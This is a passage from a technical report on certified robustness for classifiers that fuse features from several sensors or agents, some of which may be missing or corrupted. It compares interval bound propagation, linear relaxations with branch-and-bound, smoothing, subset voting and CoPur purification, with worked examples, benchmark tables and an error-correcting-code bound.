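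The loss of accuracy is small when many agents can make the prediction alone or in small groups. On the smartphone data without an attack, ablation was correct 82.2% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the undefended system. The loss could be severe in the payment example. CoPur avoids this problem because its classifier receives the complete purified vector and can compare any two agents. However, CoPur does need redundancy between the agents.

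## Interval bounds and other deterministic certificates

A vote over small groups of agents can miss clues that depend on two agents at once. Interval bounds let a fusion centre keep a classifier that receives every feature. The centre replaces each uncertain number with a range and calculates how far the class scores can move within those ranges. If the same class has the highest score throughout, the answer cannot change. The calculation uses no random samples, so unlike randomised smoothing it has no failure probability.

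### Carrying bounds through the network

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, carry a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, one layer at a time. Let L and U be the bounds on a layer's input x. The centre and radius of each interval are

μ = (L + U)/2 and r = (U − L)/2.

A linear layer Wx + b turns them into

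μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The output lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction its weight makes most harmful. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its new bounds are simply ReLU(L) and ReLU(U).

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum has centre 0 and radius 2, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, which proves that y is never negative.

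At the last layer, the correct class y must beat every other class z even in the worst case:

L_y − U_z > 0,

where L_y is the lower bound on the score of y and U_z the upper bound on the score of z. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. It suits ℓ∞ perturbations especially well because the ℓ∞ ball is already a box, with radius ε for every input.

### Why the bounds are loose

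If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as independent. A single linear layer avoids this error because the weights 1 and −1 on the same input cancel before the interval calculation takes absolute values. But if one layer copies x into two neurons and the next subtracts one from the other, the intervals no longer show that the neurons are equal. Mao and colleagues report that such errors grow exponentially with the network's depth.

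The same error can occur in the final test. Suppose a hidden neuron x lies in [0, 1] and the two class scores are 3x + 1 and 2x + 0.5. The first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2.5, so the test gives a lower bound of −1.5 on their difference, which is too low to certify the prediction. But the difference is x + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the scores inside the last linear layer and bound the difference directly.

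### Training a network to suit the bounds

Interval bounds are usually useless on an ordinary network, but training can make them tight. Gowal and colleagues construct a set of worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and all the others at their upper bounds. They then minimise

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to the intended radius, because starting with wide intervals makes it unstable.

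This *certified training* discourages large weights, which widen the intervals, and Mao and colleagues find that it leaves fewer neurons active. Discouraging large weights also makes it harder to fit the data. Their seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, but only 67.49% after interval training at ε = 2/255 and 48.51% at ε = 8/255.

In exchange, we know almost exactly how robust the network is. At 2/255, 55.99% of the images are certified and the network classifies 56.10% correctly under the attacks that Mao and colleagues tried, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. An adversarially trained network of the same design classifies 72.41% correctly under attack and may well be more robust, but its certified accuracy is close to zero.

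The "close to zero" figure is a rough estimate because Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tried 500 images per dataset and certified 1.2% for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On the 200-class TinyImageNet, he certified 17.4% at 1/255. At the TinyImageNet rate, about 15% of ten-image samples would contain no certifiable image.

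Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks than training with looser ones. Mao and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the loss, which is less smooth and sometimes jumps when the bounds are tighter. In their own tests, a method that tightens the last stage was slightly better than plain intervals at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 but worse at 8/255.

More successful methods mix intervals with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss on an attacked input and the loss on the worst-case interval scores. SABR uses intervals only for a small box around an attacked input. Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A separate program called a verifier provides the proof after training.

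Two newer methods also train a "student" network to copy an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma's CC-Dist keeps the student's features (the activations before its last layer) close to the teacher's, and uses intervals to limit how far an attack can move them. AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities and applies intervals separately.

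### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

A verifier can afford tighter bounds than a training program, because it doesn't have to compute them for every image at every training step. Most of the looseness comes from undecided ReLUs, those whose input may be negative or positive. The interval rule gives such a neuron the range from 0 to U, whatever its input. A *linear relaxation* keeps the connection to the input by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines:

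αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ U(x − L)/(U − L),

where α may be any number from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why such replacements are sound. The enclosed region contains every point on the true ReLU curve, so the relaxed network can produce every output of the real one. If all the margins in the relaxed network are positive, so are the real ones.

Take one input x between −1 and 1, and let the margin between two classes be

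2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) + 0.5.

The first two terms always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere. Intervals give a lower bound of −1.5. The linear relaxation replaces the first ReLU with αx and the second with its upper line, x + 1, so the margin is at least (2α − 1)x − 0.5. This bound can fall to −1.5 when α is 0 or 1, which is no better than intervals, but it is always −0.5 when α is 0.5. A good verifier therefore searches for the best α for each neuron.

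Even the best α leaves this margin uncertified. *Branch-and-bound*, which divides the problem into cases, can certify it with two. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and the margin is 2x − 2x + 0.5 = 0.5. If x is negative, both ReLUs return 0 and the margin is again 0.5.

In a larger network, the verifier splits one undecided neuron, bounds both cases, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or a real counterexample. This makes it *complete*, unlike interval bounds or a linear relaxation alone. But n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30, so practical verifiers stop at a time limit and count any unresolved input as uncertified.

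Exhaustive search can also find attacks that ordinary testing misses. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that their network still classified correctly after an attack with ten random starts and 200 steps from each, which could change each pixel by at most 0.1. An exhaustive search under the same limit found a change that made the network classify the image as a "two".

### Certified accuracy in 2026

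The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. Mao and colleagues measured the first two methods. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six training runs. Melis and colleagues report the figures for AD-CERT and SortNet. The networks labelled "competition" come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

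| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| Competition, standard width | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
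| Competition, wide | 85.37 / 60.28 | 57.74 / 34.60 | 41.89 / 28.35 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At small radii, the newer methods have improved both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, none of the ReLU networks beats well-tuned interval training by more than about half a point in certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.04% in 2018. Small differences between methods also depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 59.80%, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

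SortNet does best at 8/255 because of its architecture. It is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that changing every input by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The top class's lead over any other can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so a lead of more than 2ε certifies the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such global limits are often much too loose for ordinary networks. SortNet has the limit built into its design, but its results at the smaller radii are poor.

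On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' network to 14.12% for CC-Dist. CC-Dist classifies only 28.62% of clean images correctly, so certified training is still far from practical use on varied photographs.

Deterministic certificates most clearly outperform smoothing at larger ℓ∞ radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 certificates from dual smoothing cover only 8.8% of the images, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT. The gap is much smaller at 2/255. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of that size, and the diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.25 certified 57.0% of the images at this ℓ2 radius.

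### What verification costs

The wide competition network for 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. This doesn't prove that it is less robust, because the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the wide network's test images. If all those images were robust, its worst-case accuracy would be 74.61% instead of 60.28%. Across all six competition networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out. These attempts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

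Verification also requires expensive hardware. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), each verification experiment on CIFAR-10 used a data-centre graphics processor, 14 processor cores and 220 gigabytes of memory.

Neural network verifiers now attempt networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the annual competition's benchmarks. The 18 test problems for VGG-16 allow changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven submitted tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

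However, parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the same competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers shrank them because transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

A deterministic proof can still be wrong if the verifier has a bug. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and subtracts 150 for an incorrect one. It also includes test problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding is a subtler problem because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the real network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter rules do not settle cases extremely close to a class boundary.

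### Unknown blocks as intervals

Intervals can be placed on features instead of pixels. safeNLP, a set of competition problems, converts each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the same sentence. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that encode data for transmission, likewise places intervals on the coded symbols instead of the original input.

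A fusion centre could use boxes for missing and corrupted blocks. We built the following method from the formulas of Gowal and colleagues, and it is not a published defence. Suppose every feature lies in a fixed range, such as [0, 1]. Each number in a missing block gets this full range, and each number in a received block that we trust gets an interval of zero width. If the received blocks are uncorrupted, the complete clean vector lies in this box. A positive margin over the whole box therefore proves that the missing values could not have changed the classifier's answer.

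Corrupted blocks are not identified in advance, so the fusion centre repeats the calculation for every choice of q received blocks, each time giving the chosen blocks their full range as well. With ten agents, two of them corrupted and none missing, there are 45 choices, which take about as much computation as 90 runs of the classifier. One of the 45 boxes must contain the true vector, because one choice includes both corrupted agents. If the same class wins in all 45 boxes, the classifier would also assign that class to the true vector.

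Take three agents that send one feature each, between 0 and 1, and a classifier with the margin

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1.5.

If the fusion centre receives (1, 1, 1), a single unknown feature can lower the margin from 1.5 only as far as 0.5. This certifies the answer against any one corrupted agent. It also covers one missing agent if the other two send 1. With two unknown features, the margin can fall to −0.5, so there is no certificate. Better bounds would not help, because intervals are exact for a single linear formula and the vector (1, 0, 0) produces the other answer.

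If the features can only be 0 or 1, this classifier is a majority vote, and the test gives the same results as the vote-gap rule. Unlike that rule, boxes work with any classifier, including one that compares two agents. But if a classifier warns of fraud based entirely on whether the card and the phone are in different cities, a false location from either agent can remove the warning, so no sound method can certify that classifier's answer against arbitrary changes to either block.

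An attack can also prevent a certificate without changing the answer. If the clean vector is (1, 1, 1) and the third agent sends 0, the margin is still positive at 0.5. But the fusion centre must allow for the first agent being the false one, which lowers the worst-case margin to −0.5. CoPur would do better if all clean vectors had three equal entries, because it would recover (1, 1, 1). The boxes do not use this redundancy, so they include combinations that honest agents would never send.

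The method fails if a feature the classifier uses can take any value, because the feature's interval is then infinitely wide and the lower bound on the margin is minus infinity. Even a limit of ±20 is too wide in the example, since one unknown feature could lower the margin to −19.5. The fusion centre must enforce the range itself, because a hijacked agent would not respect it.

The classifier can clip every received number to [0, 1] as its first step. The certificate then holds even if a missing or false value lies outside that range, because the classifier uses only the clipped value. Clipping may lower ordinary accuracy if honest agents often send numbers above 1, but training the classifier on clipped features would limit the drop.

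The image results in the table are a poor guide to how accurate such a classifier would be. An unknown feature in [0, 1] has a radius of 0.5, about 16 times the radius of 8/255, although only a few blocks are uncertain rather than the whole input. An obvious experiment would be to use certified training and give a few randomly chosen blocks their full range at each step. Linear relaxations could then tighten the bounds from the 45 calculations, but each box would take more computation.

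### Why CoPur's search is hard to bound

The same boxes could be carried through CoPur's purifier and then the classifier, but the purifier is a search with up to 100 gradient steps in its first stage and ten in its second. Each step runs the autoencoder and computes a gradient, so the whole search is like a network more than a hundred times as deep as the autoencoder.

Interval arithmetic handles such a search badly even when the problem is easy. Suppose the program looks for the number 2 by repeating the step

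x ← x − 0.5(x − 2).

Each step replaces x with x − (x − 2)/2, which halves its distance to 2. If x starts in [0, 4], the true range after one step is [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives [0, 4] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 5]. The true width falls from 4 to 2, but the calculated width rises to 6. After ten steps, the true width is about 0.004 and the calculated width is about 231.

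Simplifying the step to 0.5x + 1 removes the error here, but CoPur's steps can't be simplified like this because they pass through a nonlinear autoencoder. Its objective also adds block distances without squaring them, so the gradient for a block can change direction abruptly when the estimate passes through the received value. The first stage also stops early if the gradient becomes small, so different vectors in the same box may take different numbers of steps. None of this affects CoPur's theorems, which concern only the exact minimum.

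Interval bounds are more promising after purification. If CoPur's conditions hold, the remaining error is then at most Δ in the ℓ2 norm, so the fusion centre could give each feature a radius of Δ and bound the classifier directly, without a smoothing vote. The resulting box in 320 dimensions is much larger than the ℓ2 ball inside it, with corners almost 18Δ from the centre. For the first linear layer, however, the fusion centre can calculate the ball's exact effect on each neuron by setting the neuron's radius to Δ times the ℓ2 norm of its weight vector. It can then use intervals as usual for the later layers.

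### A radius for one sensitive class

Some adversaries want only one kind of mistake, such as a spammer who wants a filter to accept spam but gains nothing if it rejects an honest message. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson et al., NeurIPS 2023) uses this asymmetry to obtain a certificate without tracking bounds through each layer.

Their classifier applies a simple feature map φ, then a convex function g, whose graph curves upwards or is straight. It returns the sensitive class, such as "spam", if g(φ(x)) is positive. The map must be *Lipschitz*, meaning that moving x by some distance moves φ(x) by at most a constant K times that distance. In the experiments, φ(x) contains x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is the average input. For this map, K is at most √2 in the ℓ2 norm and 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

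To make g convex, Pfrommer and colleagues build it from ReLUs and forbid negative weights between hidden layers. The original features may also enter later layers directly, with weights of either sign. A convex function never falls below a straight line or plane that touches its graph. If ∇g is the slope of g at φ(x), an attack δ can therefore lower g by at most K‖∇g‖* ‖δ‖, which gives the certified radius

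g(φ(x)) / (K ‖∇g‖*).

Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. Calculating this radius takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For example, let φ leave a single number x unchanged, and let g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3, g is 8 and its slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The answer stays the same within a distance of 2, so the certificate is valid but not exact. At x = 0, the classifier returns the other class. The tangent there is flat and shows only that g is never below −1. Certifying this answer would require an upper bound on g, which a tangent to a convex function cannot provide.

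This is why the method certifies only one class. A user can shift the threshold to get larger certified radii for spam, but the filter then rejects more legitimate messages. In the extreme case, it labels everything spam and has an infinite certified radius. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at a threshold where the two classes have equal ordinary accuracy. They report certified radii competitive with the best existing methods on several two-class problems, including a malware dataset, with much less computation.

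The formula assumes a limited perturbation, so by itself it does not cover a hijacked agent. Convexity could still help with unknown blocks, through a further construction made in this report. If φ leaves the features unchanged, minimising g over one of the fusion centre's 45 boxes is a convex problem, so any local minimum is global. Even if the search stops early, the tangent at the point reached gives a valid lower bound for the whole box. A bank could use this only for payments that still carry a fraud warning. It could not use it to rule out that two false blocks removed the warning from a payment the classifier calls honest, because that class has no certificate.

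## The certificates compared on one corrupted and incomplete input

Each kind of certificate covers some attacks on the ten-sensor system but not others. To compare them, suppose that every agent sends 32 numbers and the fusion centre clips each one to the range from 0 to 1. There are two classes, "sitting" and "not sitting". Smoothing uses 1,000 noisy copies, with noise of σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.001. In the voting scheme, each agent has one vote. For CoPur, the autoencoder's error δ is 0.2 and all agents have identical features, which is a favourable case.

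The comparison also includes a variant of smoothing that certifies features instead of labels. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the input of an encoder, a network that turns data into features, and average the resulting feature vectors. Their certificate concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let s be the average of (1 + cosine similarity)/2 between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean input. If an adversary moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the averaged features of the altered input have a cosine similarity to the clean features of at least

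2Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that this is positive. The proof applies the usual smoothing bound to a score between 0 and 1 in place of a share of votes.

Ordinary encoders do poorly on noisy inputs, so Xia and colleagues put a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it. With these additions, the average radius within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5 rose from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP, a widely used image encoder, at σ = 0.5. In the ten-sensor system, the joined vector can serve as the input and the classifier's hidden layers as the encoder.

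### Small noise on every sensor

If an adversary can shift every number by up to 0.02, interval bounds represent this threat set exactly. The fusion centre gives each feature a radius of 0.02 and, with about as much computation as two ordinary runs, may prove that no such shift changes the classifier's answer. This method requires no assumption about the data, but it rarely succeeds on a network without certified training.

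Gaussian smoothing covers the same attack with a ball of radius 0.02 × √320, or about 0.36, which is the farthest the attack can move the joined vector. The leading class therefore needs a true share of at least 92.4%, and about 950 agreeing votes out of 1,000 are enough to establish that.

For feature-space smoothing to guarantee a similarity of 0.5, the noisy copies must have an average cosine similarity of about 0.965 to the clean features. Even then, the label may change. Suppose the fusion centre compares the features with one reference vector for each class and chooses the more similar one. If the two reference vectors are perpendicular and the clean features have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to them, a formula from Xia and colleagues shows that the label is safe only above a similarity of

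√(1 − (0.8 − 0.3)²/2) ≈ 0.935.

The noisy copies would then need an average similarity of about 0.999.

The score s is also defined at the clean input, which the fusion centre does not have during an attack. If the centre computes s at the received vector instead, the theorem still holds with the clean and received vectors swapped, so it compares the ordinary features of the received vector with the averaged features that the clean vector would have produced.

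Voting gives no certificate here because every vote depends on altered values. CoPur's theorems do not apply directly either, since they allow at most q altered blocks. The proof for an imperfect autoencoder extends to this attack if the margin of 2δ is increased by twice the total length of the noise. That length, summed over the ten blocks, is about 1.13, so Δ, the bound on the error after purification, rises from 0.13 to 0.84. The new bound is more than twice the distance that the adversary moved the vector, so smoothing the received vector directly is better.

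### One sensor missing

A certificate computed at the received input must cover every clean input that could have led to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this set can differ from the set of inputs the adversary can produce from a clean input. For example, if the adversary inserts words into a text, the certificate must cover deletions from the received text. If a block is missing, the certificate must cover every complete vector that agrees with the nine blocks that arrived.

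Interval bounds do this with a single box that gives the 32 missing numbers their full range, which clipping enforces.

Gaussian smoothing has difficulty covering the same range. If every feature in the gap is set to 0.5, the true vector may be 2.83 away, and certifying that distance requires a σ of at least 1.15, which is more than the whole range of a feature. Feature-space smoothing has the same difficulty because it uses the same kind of ball.

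Voting can easily account for a missing agent. If the nine remaining agents vote 6 to 3, the complete vote would have had the same winner. A 5 to 4 vote doesn't guarantee this, because the missing agent could have produced a tie.

Under the assumptions of its theorem for missing blocks, CoPur reduces the uncertainty from 2.83 to a Δ of 0.14. With σ = 0.25, a true share of about 71% is then enough to certify the smoothed prediction.

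### One sensor sending arbitrary values

Clipping limits the error from a hijacked sensor, but each of the sensor's 32 numbers can still be wrong by as much as 1, which shifts the vector by up to 5.66. Gaussian smoothing would need a σ of about 2.3 to certify against a shift that large. Without clipping, the shift would have no limit, so no σ would be large enough.

In the voting scheme, a 7 to 3 result proves that the false vote did not decide the outcome. Interval bounds need ten boxes, one for each agent that might be false, and about as much computation as 20 runs of the classifier. Neither proof depends on what clean features look like.

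CoPur gives a Δ of 0.16 if its recovery condition holds, however large the false values are. The fusion centre also gets an estimate of the true features, whereas a voting or interval certificate would give it only a label. The block that differs most from the estimate probably belongs to the hijacked sensor.

### One missing and two arbitrary

Here the vote-gap rule requires the nine remaining agents to vote at least 8 to 1. If all seven honest agents vote for "sitting" and the two hijacked ones vote against it, the 7 to 2 result is correct, but the fusion centre cannot certify it. Two hijackers can therefore always block the certificate, even though they cannot change the answer.

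They can often do the same to interval bounds. There are 36 ways to choose two suspects from nine agents, and each gives a box in which 96 of the 320 features have their full range. The 36 boxes take about as much computation as 72 runs. The classifier must give the same answer throughout all 36 boxes, which is unlikely if it relies heavily on a few agents.

CoPur's Δ rises to 0.25, so the smoothed classifier needs a true share of 84%. The hijackers cannot prevent this certificate if the classifier's radius around the reconstructed true features exceeds 2Δ, or about 0.51. Purification returns a point within Δ of those features, and the radius shrinks by at most the distance between the two points, so the radius at the purified point is still more than Δ.

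Besides the general requirements listed in the table, every certificate needs a limit on the adversary, either a distance or a number of corrupted blocks, and nobody can check that limit by inspecting the model.

| Method | Threat set | What is guaranteed | Assumption about the data | Can it be checked on a trained model? | Deterministic or probabilistic | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
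| Gaussian smoothing | Changes of limited ℓ2 length | Smoothed prediction | None; a known range if blocks are missing | Yes | Probabilistic | 1,000 to 100,000 classifier runs |
| Feature-space smoothing | Changes of limited ℓ2 length to the encoder's input | Direction of the features; prediction for some classifiers | None; a known range if blocks are missing | Yes | Probabilistic | 10,000 encoder runs in the experiments |
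| Subset voting | Any values in q blocks, m blocks missing | Prediction of the vote | None | Yes | Deterministic if every vote is counted | 10 small models, or up to 11,000 sampled votes |
| Interval bounds | A range for every feature; unknown blocks get their full range | Prediction of the classifier itself | Known ranges, which clipping can enforce | Yes | Deterministic | About 2 runs per box |
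| CoPur | Any values in q blocks, m blocks missing | Features, to within Δ | Clean vectors fit the autoencoder and their differences are spread over the agents | Not at present | Deterministic, if the search finds the minimum | Up to 110 search steps; a few seconds |
| CoPur, then smoothing | As for CoPur | Smoothed prediction | As for CoPur | The vote, but not Δ | Probabilistic | The search plus 1,000 classifier runs |

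### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

On CIFAR-10, a diffusion denoiser with smoothing certified 57.0% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and AD-CERT certified 35.84% against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Feature partition aggregation certified at least half of the images against changes to 13 pixels. These results don't show which defence is strongest, because each certificate covers a different kind of change to the image.

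Turning one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 image white changes three numbers by 1 each and moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, in the ℓ2 norm. Changing all 3,072 numbers in its 1,024 pixels by 8/255, or about 0.03, moves it almost the same distance, 1.74. A certificate for 13 pixels covers only the first alteration, one for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 covers only the second, and the smoothing certificate at radius 0.5 covers neither.

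A limited comparison is possible if one threat set contains the other. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, so smoothing's 57.0% can be compared with AD-CERT's 65.08% on the smaller ℓ∞ set. This is a little unfair to smoothing, because its certificate covers the whole ℓ2 ball.

The percentages may also measure different things. With σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues certified that 98.1% of images keep a feature similarity above 0.5 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 for the SigLIP 2 encoder. This percentage does not involve labels. In the ten-sensor example, the label was safe only when the similarity was above 0.935.

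Interval bounds also certify the fusion centre's ordinary classifier, whereas voting and smoothing certify a new classifier that replaces it. Liu and colleagues object to randomised ablation for this reason, since a stable vote may differ from what the ordinary classifier would have predicted without an attack.

Surveys and benchmarks have mostly evaluated each family of certificates on its own. Li and colleagues separated deterministic from probabilistic certificates because the two have different meanings and support different models. They ran the deterministic verifiers on a shared collection of trained networks and found complete verification the best choice for relatively small ones. Methods based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that requires more computation, usually took too long. For probabilistic certificates, they compared the best results from training and certification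 combined. Methods based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma did best against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, come closer to a direct comparison. They apply smoothing and interval training to the same kinds of image classifier, all Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions. But they define certified accuracy over an ℓ2 radius for smoothing and over an ℓ∞ bound for intervals, and the certified results they list among their contributions cover only smoothing. They compare the defences with each other on robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack.

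### A limit on every defence

Some attacks defeat every defence. Suppose four agents each send one number. The clean vector is (0, 0, 0, 0) when the user is sitting and (0, 1, 1, 1) when the user is walking. The fourth agent is missing, and the adversary controls one of the other three.

If the user is sitting and the adversary makes the second agent send 1, the fusion centre receives (0, 1, 0, –). If the user is walking and the adversary makes the third agent send 0, the fusion centre again receives (0, 1, 0, –). It has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If it chooses at random instead, its probabilities of answering "sitting" and "walking" cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one case it is right no more than half the time.

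The argument works for any two clean inputs of different classes that differ only in the missing blocks and in at most 2q of the blocks that arrived. The differing blocks that arrived can be split into two groups of at most q each. If the first input is true, the adversary replaces the first group with the second input's values. If the second input is true, the adversary replaces the second group with the first input's values. The fusion centre receives the same vector in both cases.

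A certificate at that received vector could still prove that the model gives the same answer on both clean inputs, but the model would then be wrong on one of them even without an attack.

If the adversary also chooses which m blocks go missing, the limit depends on d, the smallest number of blocks in which two clean inputs of different classes differ. No defence can always be right if d is at most 2q + m. If d is larger, the fusion centre can in principle always be right by searching all possible clean inputs for one that matches all but at most q of the received blocks, and returning its class. That input differs from the true one in at most 2q received blocks and m missing ones, so it must belong to the same class.

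This defence requires a complete list of clean inputs and unlimited computation. CoPur replaces the list with an autoencoder and the exhaustive search with gradient descent.

### The same rule in error-correcting codes

The sum 2q + m comes from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. A sender encodes a message as a longer string of symbols, called a codeword. The receiver may get some symbols wrong (*errors*) and lose others at known positions (*erasures*). The receiver can always correct q errors and m erasures if and only if every two codewords differ in more than 2q + m positions. The proof is the same as the one above, with corrupted blocks as errors and missing blocks as erasures.

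The simplest code sends the same symbol M times. Two different codewords then differ in all M positions, so the condition is

M > 2q + m.

A unanimous vote of M agents is this code, with the class as the repeated symbol, and the vote-gap rule gives the same condition.

CoPur's identical agents also form a repetition code, in which the repeated symbol is a whole block. The error bound for these agents has M − m − 2q in its denominator, so it too is valid only if M is greater than 2q + m. This resemblance is expected, since CoPur's method comes from work on decoding.

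Codes can also protect information without repeating it. Suppose one agent sends a card's position a along a road, another sends a phone's position b, and a third sends the difference a − b. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so different clean vectors differ in at least two blocks. The fusion centre can therefore restore one missing block, but it cannot correct a false one.

The same counting argument also limits how many corrupted and missing agents the smartphone system can fully recover from. With a linear decoder of the size used there, some pairs of outputs differ in at most six of the ten blocks, so full recovery requires 2q + m to be at most five. Two corrupted agents and one missing agent reach that limit, and another missing agent would exceed it. Unlike an error-correcting code, a phone's set of sensors is not designed to keep outputs far apart.

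### What each method gives up

In the card and phone example, suppose a classifier compares the card's position a with the phone's position b and warns of fraud if they differ. If the phone sends nothing, CoPur can calculate b from the other two numbers, and its theorem for missing blocks guarantees the result. The interval method allows b to take any value, so its box contains both matching and different positions, and the method cannot certify an answer. A voter that has only the card's position cannot compare the two.

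CoPur succeeds here because it uses the relation between the agents, but its guarantee depends on that relation holding. If the third agent measured the distance an hour earlier, the restored position may be wrong. With only two blocks left, any pair of values fits the relation, so the received data would not reveal the mistake. The relation is even harder to check in a trained autoencoder, where it is encoded in the network's weights.

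Voting certificates remain valid if the relation between the agents changes, because their proof does not depend on that relation. Smoothing and interval bounds keep the joint information that small voters lose, but they need a limit on how far the features can move. Clipping provides a limit, but that limit is often too large to be useful.

A fusion centre with reliable redundancy does best to purify and then smooth. Without that redundancy, voting is safer if individual agents can predict the class, and interval bounds are worth trying if the class depends on combinations of agents.

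### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for less computation or a larger certified region. *PROVEN* (2018) assumes that the perturbation is random with a known distribution, and certifies the probability that the prediction stays the same. It derives this probability from existing worst-case bounds with almost no extra computation. With at least 99.99% confidence, its certificates improved on those of CROWN, a worst-case verifier, by up to about 75%. This guarantee could suit a sensor with electrical noise, but not a hijacked sensor, because the hijacker does not choose values at random.

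ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, allows a deliberate attack but gives its guarantee only on average over inputs. To set its threshold, it runs a full certificate once on each of n clean calibration inputs. A false approval can occur only for an input that the full certificate rejects. The program therefore adds noise to the rejected inputs and counts how many of them, k, the cheap test would approve. It chooses the least strict threshold for which

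(1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where α is the permitted rate of false approvals and r is the size of the attack.

With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and 500 calibration inputs, the test that needs less computation may approve up to 12 of the rejected inputs at r = 0.14, but only one at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75, even approving none (k = 0) violates the inequality, and the program would need about 1,200 calibration inputs to approve anything. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, which explains why they report no result for this version at that radius.

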